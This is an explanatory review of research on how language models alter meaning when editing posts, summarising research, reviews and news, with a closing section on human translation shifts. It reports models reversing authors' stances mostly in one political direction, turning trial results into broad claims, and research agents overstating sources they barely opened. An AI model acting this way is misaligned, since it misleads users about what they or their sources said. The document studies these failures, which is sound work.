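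Nine models rewrote the Twitter posts and turned the arguments into new posts. Eight were open-weight models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. All had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For the Twitter posts, each model received three separate requests, which were to improve the post, make it more engaging and write a more polished version. It responded to each request five times, giving 15 rewrites of every post per model. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

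To score a text, Tsirtsis and colleagues first averaged the embeddings of the human-written texts on each side of a topic. A classifier then measured how similar a new text was to the average text in favour (*f*) and to the average text against (*a*), and converted the two similarities into a score:

score = e^(f/T) / (e^(f/T) + e^(a/T))

A score near 1 means in favour and a score near 0 means against. The number T controls how sharply the score responds to a small difference in similarity. The final score combines five such classifiers, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined classifier correctly labelled 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments. Its accuracy was lowest on feminism, at 82%.

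The score shows how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, which is only a rough guide to how strong its opinion is. For example, one Twitter user joked that people asked them about becoming a vicar so often that it might happen. The post scored 0.23 on atheism, while Gemma 3 27B's version, which added a request for prayers, scored 0.06. The new version is more recognisably religious, but neither text argues against atheism.

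If x is the score of the original and y the score of the rewrite, then y − x is the shift that the model introduced. Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed these shifts with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data with repeated measurements:

y − x = b₀ + b₁ × side + (effect of the post) + (effect of the prompt) + error

They interpret b₀ as the average bias over posts on both sides, and b₁ allows the shift to differ between posts for and against. The two effects in brackets account for some posts and prompts producing larger shifts than others. Without them, the analysis would treat 15 rewrites of one unusual post as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

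The average shift can be positive even if a model did not soften the opposing side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts in favour go from 0.70 to 0.90 and posts against go from 0.30 to 0.20. The shifts are +0.20 and −0.10, so the average over both sides is +0.05, although the model made every author's opinion firmer. One has to look at the two groups separately to see whether authors ended up on the wrong side.

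### Which way the posts moved

The models mostly shifted posts on a given topic in the same direction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in a summary of the research, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that models nudged posts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Gemma 3 12B had a clear bias on all six Twitter topics, and it leaned toward "in favour" on all of them except atheism. Those topics include both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so part of the bias may be a tendency to make any post more positive about its subject.

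The main analysis leaves out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because an author would be unlikely to publish one. The percentage of rewrites that changed sides gives a good idea of the size of the problem on each topic, and the table shows it for two of the nine models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
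|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving Twitter posts** | | | | |
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| **Turning arguments into posts** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2.2 | 43.5 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
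| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Minimum wage | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| School uniforms | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

About three-fifths of Gemma 3 12B's rewrites of anti-feminist posts switched to the feminist side. The main analysis excludes rewrites that switched sides, so it leaves out most of the model's rewrites of those posts. When Tsirtsis and colleagues included the switched rewrites, the overall pattern stayed the same. Most switches were in the direction of the bias, so excluding them probably makes the average bias look smaller than it was.

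GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the author's position much less often on most topics. On gun control, though, it reversed about a fifth of the arguments against it and almost none of the arguments for it. The climate figures are less certain than the rest because the percentages imply a sample of only about 26 posts on each side.

Some of the switches look like failures to understand the post. One user mocked alarm about melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and Ministral 3 8B returned a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Misread sarcasm is a less likely explanation for another switch, in which a post asked whether the country was "so desperate" as to consider a woman over 60 for president and Qwen3 32B turned it into praise for experience and resilience. That post expressed its opinion through an insult, so removing the insult to make the post polite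 also removed the opinion. If posts on one side of a topic are ruder than posts on the other, making posts polite could be enough to bias the rewrites toward the politer side.

The classifiers also misplace about 18% of human-written posts on feminism, which is close to GPT-5.6 Luna's 18.8% rate of switching. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had scored correctly, so only the rewrites could be misclassified. Random mistakes should produce switches in both directions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's were almost all in one direction. But the classifiers might also be biased toward one side when they score polished prose.

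Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by telling Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views while it edited. The biases shifted as expected, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but this check would not reveal whether the classifiers have a constant lean. Human readers could detect one, and the researchers recommend involving them in future work.

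The cause of the bias is a separate question. Its direction only moderately matches the opinions the models express when asked directly. In a test of how X's chatbot Grok explains posts, researchers traced a bias on abortion to one line in the platform's instructions.

### Evidence that content survives

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about content. In their main editing experiment, they gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT, with requests such as to correct the grammar, improve the clarity or make the text more concise.

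The study compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Across all texts, models and prompts, 87% of the scores were above 0.95. But the rewrites were more alike in style than the originals, with 21% to 50% less variance in writing complexity. This variance also fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts published after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike.

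A rewrite can score high on similarity to the original and still lose details. In one story, a narrator struggles against leather straps that bind their wrists and legs to a wooden chair. GPT-3.5's concise version mentions straps and a chair, but no leather, wood, wrists or legs. The gist survives, as Sourati and colleagues concluded. In an argument, however, losing a single *perhaps* can make the author sound more certain. Stories and research papers also contain fewer contested opinions for a model to change than posts about abortion or gun control do.

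The contrast with the student essays is smaller than it looks. For embeddings scaled to length 1, similarity converts to distance by a simple formula:

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. When the models had the expert's comments, their "minimal" revisions moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31, which Abdulhai and colleagues consider large. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different embedding networks and the essay distances come from a two-dimensional plot. But edits of similar size could have led Sourati and colleagues to conclude that content survives and Abdulhai and colleagues to conclude that meaning changes. The first group judged edits by how close they came to perfect similarity, while the second compared them with the smaller changes that students made themselves.

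### When human readers judge the meaning

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models were told to rewrite claims from scientific papers while preserving their meaning. Four language-technology researchers judged 282 of the rewrites and considered 81.8% consistent with the original. The share was 74.5% when models were asked to impress peer reviewers, and 90% when they only inserted one decorative word such as *noteworthy*.

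The annotators often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their agreement measured 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each label 82% of claims unchanged at random will agree on about 70% of them (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). A kappa of 0.25 then implies that the annotators actually agreed on about 78%. Wu and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, and a measure designed for that situation gave 0.71. Both results are compatible with annotators who agree that most rewrites are acceptable but disagree about how much change is acceptable.

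It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rewrite has changed a claim. In one example, the original claim is that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates, and a rewrite in a more cautious tone changes the figure to "approximately 46.6%". A reader could consider the added word harmless or object that it makes an exact figure sound like an estimate.

These small hedges also affected how other models judged the claims. Wu and colleagues had 11 models check each claim against a table or figure from its paper. After a cautious rewrite, every model became more likely to consider the claim supported, even when the evidence contradicted it. Correcting the grammar changed these judgements very little. This fits the student essay results, where the shifts were small when models were told only to correct grammar. However, the human annotators did not judge the lightest edits, those to grammar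 or fluency.

A model can also preserve most arguments' positions and still be biased in how it changes the rest. In the experiment with social media posts, GPT-5.6 Luna kept about 89% of the gun control arguments on their original side, which is higher than the 81.8% that the annotators accepted. But about 97% of the arguments that changed sides ended up in favour of gun control.

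## What do summaries add, drop and tilt?

Unlike an edit, a summary has to leave things out. A model that cuts a 5,000-word report to 100 words has to judge which parts matter enough to keep. Omission becomes a problem when the missing parts are regularly of one kind. Summaries of research often drop the details that limit a finding, such as who took part and for how long, so the finding seems broader than it did in the original. Summaries of reviews and interviews change the tone of their sources fairly often, though in no single direction. It is harder to tell whether summaries pull political articles toward the centre, because the programs that score political leaning make many mistakes.

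Regular omissions are especially harmful when someone compares many summaries. LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes a study of this problem by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and colleagues, *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (2026). The study covers omission (leaving out something in the source) and injection (adding something that isn't in it). Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B) summarised the risk sections of S&P 500 companies' annual reports and transcripts of their earnings calls from 2005 to 2024.

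Errors in such data can distort a comparison between groups if they are more common in one group than the other. Suppose 40 of 100 banks and 40 of 100 retailers report a risk of lawsuits. If a model omits the risk from a tenth of the summaries that should mention it in each group, both counts fall to 36 and the groups still look equal. If it omits the risk from a tenth of those summaries for banks and half for retailers, the counts are 36 and 20, and banks appear almost twice as likely to report the risk.

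### How a finding becomes broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad claim in the statements of results.

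| Kind of broad claim | Narrower version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: covers a whole category, with no quantity | Two-thirds of the patients slept better | Patients sleep better |
| Present tense | The drug improved sleep | The drug improves sleep |
| Action-guiding | The drug improves sleep | Doctors should offer the drug |

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it made such a claim when its source made none. They did not judge whether the broader claim was true, because they were testing whether the summary matched the source.

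One of the abstracts they used reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions (a kind of early heartbeat) per day than avoiding caffeine. According to ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about coffee drinkers in general. The summary also drops the daily count and the comparison with avoiding caffeine. The meaning of *significantly* has probably changed too. In a trial report it refers to a statistical test, but in a general statement many readers will take it to mean "by much". The summary did open with "The results suggest", but readers can't tell from that hedge that the evidence came from one group of people.

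The models differed widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained a broad claim. The table shows what percentage of each model's summaries of all 100 abstracts contained one after a plain request, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination of model and request.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
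|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad claim. That figure compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

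odds = p / (1 − p)

A rise from 20% to 89% increases the odds from 0.25 to about 8.1, a 32-fold increase (39-fold after statistical adjustment). The percentage is only about 4.5 times as high.

The comparison with human writers used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the odds ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The experts were also a more demanding standard than university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

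Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they have not tested this. There was also nothing in the instruction about samples, quantities or tense, which may explain why it failed to help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

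Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, did help. At 0, the software picks the most probable word each time, and the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7.

The headline figures depend heavily on tense. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of new overgeneralisations under every prompt equals the number of switches from past to present tense. Some of those switches would bother few readers, such as when DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers where the abstract had "was associated". Others matter more. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which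 drops the doses, the placebo and the time limit.

### Do newer models still do it?

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and all ten are now old. Research on later models suggests that the problem persists, though most of it has measured related changes rather than repeating the experiment.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether models change how certain a claim sounds. In one test, they gave five models tasks based on 500 academic abstracts, including summarising them as if for a literature review. GPT-5.4 mini then matched each finding to its counterpart in the output and judged which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the findings, depending on the model, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. Belem and colleagues checked their judging method against 129 people, but only for single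 sentences, so the results for whole abstracts are less secure.

Larger models were tested only on single sentences, and the direction in which they shifted certainty was less consistent. When rewriting a scientific finding as if for *The New York Times*, Claude Opus 4.7 changed how certain the finding sounded in 56% of cases, more often raising the certainty than lowering it. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% of cases, raising it in 15% and lowering it about twice as often.

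Two of Peters and Chin-Yee's findings about remedies did not carry over to the sentence tests. First, always choosing the most probable word, which is the lowest temperature setting, increased the distortion in every model. The two studies measured different things, but a low temperature does not always reduce distortion. Second, instructions helped when they named the right property. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the degree of certainty. On news rewrites, this cut the rate of changed certainty from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases.

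*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied models that search for documents and write a report on them. It uses "smoothing" for conclusions that go further than the cited documents allow. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits or contrary results. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant materially misleading.

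On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had been the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, so a ranking from one task and year is a poor guide to another. The scores probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the scoring model had rated that high.

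Part of the cause was that the models had barely read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and Luna worked almost entirely from short search extracts. A model that never sees a study's limitations can't report them. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents, which is closer to an ordinary request for a summary. These are the percentages of conclusions that scored 3 or more, on a slightly smaller set of questions:

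| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions to match claims to evidence | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and the same instructions | 12 | 25 |

Models still overstated documents they had been given. Combining the documents with instructions to report limits worked much better than either alone, presumably because such instructions are of little use without the pages that contain the limits.

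The choice of source text also affects the result. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually took a paper's main finding to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test covered only one model and one publisher, but it suggests that some of the exaggeration in a summary can come from the paper itself.

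Another possible reason is that models favour broad statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them.

Tests on medical texts have given mixed results. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a cancer guideline and often described modest effects as "practice-changing". *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found no significant differences between experts' summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation and those by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The researchers generated each summary only once, so they could have missed a modest difference. A consensus statement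 also consists largely of general recommendations, so a model has less room to broaden them.

### Changes of tone in reviews and interviews

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of their source. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN, and GPT-4o-mini classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

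UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives 26.5%. It describes a later conference version, which added Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B for a total of six models. The earlier, lower figure is the plain average of eight results, one for each of four models on each of the two collections. If the later version used the same method and the first four models' results stayed the same, the two new models would have to average about 36% to bring the overall average to 26.5%. The university also describes the changes as affecting reviews, but the earlier average includes the interviews. For reviews alone, it was 20%.

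Neither number shows whether the summaries became more positive or more negative. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3 mini. In interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries went from negative to neutral, but another 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. In total, 8.1% of GPT-3.5's review summaries moved toward negative and 7.9% toward positive. A three-way label also exaggerates small differences, because one adjective can change the category of a text near the boundary between neutral and negative.

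The university reports that 84% of participants who read a model's summary of a product review said they would buy the product, against 52% of those who read the original. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The experiment had 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries changed that way. The experiment shows that reversing a review can sway buyers, but a typical summary would have a much smaller effect.

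Alessa and colleagues also compared summaries with different parts of their sources. About 6% of the summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. A summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with a complaint could therefore be more favourable than the review itself, even if the model has no preference for praise.

### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

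Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing in 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, each about a sentence long, by 27 systems ranging from small early models to GPT-4 and Claude. In one case, the human-written summary says that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary of the same article says that the country has been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. This wording adds an emotional slant to the news and leaves out most of what happened.

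Three models voted on whether each summary was framed. Pastorino and Moosavi then corrected for errors in the votes by having experts check 320 of the summaries. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels, and also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". If q is the proportion that the models labelled as framed, the corrected rate is:

rate = 0.778 × q + 0.163 × (1 − q)

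The corrected rate can't fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, so differences between systems look smaller than they do in the raw votes.

Among human-written summaries, political news had the highest rate of framing, about 53%, and health and science had the lowest, 31%. Nearly all the more capable models framed political news more often than people did, and many also did so in health and science. Small models often framed less than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute some of that to poor writing, which can be too unclear to convey a frame. Models given extra training on this type of BBC summary also framed less, which suggests that a model's rate depends partly on its training examples.

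These results don't show how much framing the models added to what was already in the articles. Each model's summary was compared with another summary, so a model would count as framing the news even if it only kept the reporter's angle, and a human summariser's removal of that angle would not count as framing. The label also doesn't record the direction of the framing.

### Does politics drift to the centre?

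Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested the political leaning of summaries using 1,000 news articles with labels from AllSides, which rates US media for political leaning. The articles were split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. Nine models wrote short summaries of each article under four instructions, one asking for a faithful summary and the others for a summary written from the left, the centre or the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. For the five commercial models, the table shows the percentage of summaries that got the intended label, which for faithful summaries is the label of the original article.

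| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |

Across all nine models, faithful summaries kept the article's political label only 38% to 44% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Most of the summaries that didn't keep the label came out as centrist, and few switched to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models systematically tend toward centrist framing.

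For faithful summaries, errors by the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, account for much of this. In a separate test on original articles, its labels agreed with those from AllSides at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.205. With three equally common labels, that means it was right about 47% of the time, and its mistakes leaned toward the centre. A model that returned every article unchanged might therefore have scored only about 47%. Summarising seems to have lowered the score by between 3 and 9 points, and some of that drop could be because a short text gives the judge less to go on.

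The other instructions provide better evidence of a pull to the centre, because the judge could recognise a strong slant. It correctly labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries but only 32% of DeepSeek's right-leaning ones, which were therefore probably milder than the instruction called for. But adding less slant than requested is different from removing a slant that an author put there.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found the reverse on a different task. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, they had 13 open-weight models combine articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries consistently gave too little space to centrist content and too much to partisan content. They used a smaller classifier that labelled each sentence separately. If that classifier applies the centrist label less readily than Gemini 3 Pro does, the two studies could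 disagree even about the same summaries. Neither result is firm enough to establish which way models lean when summarising politics. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't settle it either. It compared summaries of centrist reports with left- and right-leaning coverage of the same events, and the main difference it describes is that Gemini's summaries were closer to both sides.

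A pull to the centre, if there is one, is still a shift. Suppose one resident writes that the council must reopen Mill Street to cars immediately and another that it must never do so, and a model summarises both letters as "A resident comments on the effects of the closure." The two shifts cancel out in an average, but neither summary gives the resident's opinion. The centre is also a political position. AllSides defines it by the standards of US politics, and a view in the middle of that range might be well to one side in another country.

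A shift towards neutral wording is arguably harmless or even helpful, since someone who wants to know what happened on Mill Street can do without a columnist's adjectives. Huang and colleagues, following earlier work on news summaries, treat a high proportion of neutral sentences as a sign of fairness. But they also check whether a summary keeps the source's attitude to the people and organisations it mentions, and a neutral summary of a hostile article would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A summary can do well on both by attributing opinions. "The columnist calls the closure a disgrace" is a neutral sentence that preserves the columnist's opinion.

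## What regular changes do human translators make?

Human translators also make changes, some of them regular enough for researchers to count. They tend to state connections that the author left implicit, prefer common phrasing to unusual phrasing, and carry over patterns from the original language. Translation scholars have described such habits since the 1950s and still disagree about their causes. A model that learned from human translations could have picked up the same habits, whatever its own leanings on the subject of a text.

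There is much better evidence about how translators change grammar and connecting words than about how they change opinions. Researchers have counted thousands of cases of *that* and *but*, while most of their work on attitude relies on close readings of a few translations, often ones they noticed because of something striking.

### Shifts that a language forces and shifts that a translator chooses

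The term "shift" originally described grammatical changes. Catford (1965), in *Translation Shifts*, defined shifts as "departures from formal correspondence", meaning places where the translation doesn't use the target language's closest counterpart to the original grammatical category. *Advice* is singular in English, but French translators write the plural *des conseils*. *A medical student* becomes *un étudiant en médecine*, with a noun where English has an adjective. Neither change alters the meaning. Such shifts are routine. In a count of French texts and their English translations, only 64.6% of French definite articles became *the*.

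Sometimes a change of form also changes the meaning. Catford quotes a Russian passage that asks twice what a man called Beltov did in ten years. The first question uses *delal*, which leaves open whether he finished anything, and the second uses *sdelal*, which marks completion. English *did* can't show the difference, so Catford suggests "What did he achieve?" for the second question. That keeps the contrast, though *achieve* arguably suggests success as well as completion.

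Other shifts are the translator's own choice. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, gives the example of *he searched through my belongings*, translated into Spanish as *examinó mi bolso* ("he examined my bag"). Spanish has a phrase for belongings, *efectos personales*. The translator may have known from the story that the belongings were in a bag, but Spanish grammar did not require the narrower word.

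Catford's scheme is hard to apply to whole translations because someone first has to decide which categories in the two languages correspond. Nobody has ever fully done this, according to Cyrus's *Old Concepts, New Ideas* (2009). Cyrus also reports that early writers mostly treated shifts as a regrettable result of differences between languages, acceptable only where a more literal version would sound wrong. By around 1990, however, Kitty van Leuven-Zwart was recording the shifts in published translations of fiction as clues to how each translator had interpreted the original.

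### From a reader's inference to the text's claim

The most studied shift is explicitation. Most readers of the invented sentences "She left. He was drunk." will infer that she left because he was drunk, but the text doesn't state this. She may have had a train to catch, and the narrator may mention his drinking to explain why he didn't notice her go.

Suppose the original only implies why a woman left, and a translator writes the equivalent of "She left because he was drunk". This keeps the likeliest reading and may even read better, but it removes the other readings, and the narrator now states her motive as fact. If the translator inferred wrongly, the translation contains a false claim that the author never made. That might not matter much in a novel, but it could in a witness statement.

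Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, proposed that translators regularly make their translations more explicit than the source texts, beyond what differences between the two languages would explain. She focused mainly on cohesion, the visible links between sentences, and took her examples from translations between English and French and between English and Hebrew. Translators have to interpret a text in order to translate it, and she suggested that this interpretation could add links and repetitions. She called explicitation "a universal strategy inherent in the process of language mediation".

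Pym (2005), in *Explaining explicitation*, describes the broad version of this idea, that translations tend to be more explicit than other texts, as one of the few apparent discoveries of translation studies.

Its harshest critic is probably Viktor Becher, who studied translations of business texts at the University of Hamburg. His *Explicitation and implicitation in translation* (2011) covers both explicitation and its opposite, implicitation, in which the translation leaves unsaid something the source stated. He takes four kinds of explicitation from the translation scholar Kinga Klaudy and tries to illustrate each.

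| Kind | Reason for the extra information | Becher's example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | The target language's grammar demands it | English *to be* becomes Spanish *ser* or *estar*, which differ in meaning |
| Optional | Readers expect a different style | *Our people* in a company report becomes German *unsere Mitarbeiter* ("our employees") |
| Pragmatic | Readers lack some background knowledge | *Die Alster* becomes *the lake Alster* |
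| Translation-inherent | The process of translating itself | "???" |

Becher added the question marks, and Klaudy gave no example of the fourth kind either. Scholars dispute whether it exists. Differences between languages and cultures are enough to explain the other three. Researchers are still collecting examples of the third kind, and *PragExTra* (2025) provides a multilingual corpus of them.

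### Four proposed universals and two laws

In the 1990s Mona Baker proposed using large collections of text to look for features that translations share regardless of the languages involved. She listed four candidates, which became known as translation universals.

| Proposed universal | What a researcher might count |
|---|---|
| Explicitation | Longer texts, more optional words such as *that* |
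| Simplification | Shorter sentences, a smaller range of vocabulary |
| Normalisation | Standard punctuation, complete sentences where the author left fragments |
| Levelling out | Less variation from one text to the next in sentence length and vocabulary |

These four changes overlap and sometimes conflict. Pym points out in *On Toury's laws of how translators translate* that explicitation makes sentences longer while simplification is supposed to make them shorter, so sentence length is poor evidence for either. Levelling out can also conflict with both, because if all translations move toward the middle, a text that was already unusually plain and explicit should become less so.

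Pym prefers two laws that the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury published in 1995. Under the law of growing standardisation, translators replace a text's peculiar features with ones common in the target language. Pym has seen translators drop the Australian expressions in his own academic writing or turn them into standard phrases. Under the law of interference, translators carry over features of the source text. Many of these go unnoticed, such as the habit of translating paragraph by paragraph, while others make the translation sound foreign.

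The laws describe opposite tendencies, one toward the habits of the target language and the other toward the source. Toury argued that the strength of each depends on social conditions. Translators standardise more where translations have a minor place in the receiving culture, and readers tolerate more interference from a prestigious language. This makes the laws more realistic than a list of universals, but also harder to refute, because almost any result will fit one of them. To test them, a researcher has to say beforehand which should be stronger in a given case.

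Pym's main complaint about Baker's list is that it omits interference. The omission turned out to matter a great deal for the best-known evidence.

### Why translated English contains more *that*

In English one can write *she said that she was happy* or *she said she was happy*. Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker compared how often translated and original English texts include the optional *that*, using about 3.5 million words of each. Because *that* adds no meaning here, translators are unlikely to think much about it. Olohan and Baker therefore hoped that it would reveal a subconscious habit of being explicit. These are their figures as Becher reports them:

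| | Translated English | Original English |
|---|---|---|
| *Say* followed by *that* | 50.2% | 23.7% |
| *Tell* followed by *that* | 62.7% | 41.5% |

The difference is large, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The first is interference, meaning that translators may have kept the word from the source language. French and Italian require an equivalent of *that* after such verbs, and Pym found the same for nearly all the languages he asked about. Olohan and Baker couldn't check this, because their collection contained only English and they didn't list the source languages. The second is normalisation, as translators may lean toward formal English and *that* is slightly more formal. Becher adds that 82% of the translated texts were fiction, so the result may not hold for other writing.

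Dorothy Kenny compared German fiction with its English translations. German has an optional *dass* that works much like *that*. Becher reports that 42% of the English sentences with *say* included *that*, and in 51% of those the translator had added it. Among the sentences without *that*, the translator had dropped a *dass* in only 21%. Kenny concluded that translators had a stronger tendency to add *that* than to omit it.

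Becher objects that this groups sentences by what the translators wrote and not by the German they were translating. Out of every 100 English sentences, about 21 had a *that* where the German had no *dass*, and about 12 had no *that* where the German had a *dass*. But the German had no *dass* in about 67 of the 100 and had one in only 33. Translators therefore added the word in 32% of the cases where they could add it (about 21 of 67) and dropped it in 37% of the cases where they could drop it (about 12 of 33). On these figures, they were no more inclined to add the word than to drop it, and additions were more common because translators had twice as many chances to make them.

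A published translation may also have passed through an editor, who could have added some of those words. Partly for this reason, Gumul (2017), in *Explicitation in Simultaneous Interpreting*, studied interpreters, who speak while they listen and have no time to revise. Her material is 240 renderings by 120 advanced students, about 75 hours of recordings. She reports that earlier studies had found explicitation to be common in interpreting, despite predictions that time pressure would prevent it, so editors can't be the whole explanation. Gumul regards explicitation as apparently universal, but interpreters deal with the same differences between languages as translators do, and Becher would look for the cause in those differences first.

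### Counting in both directions

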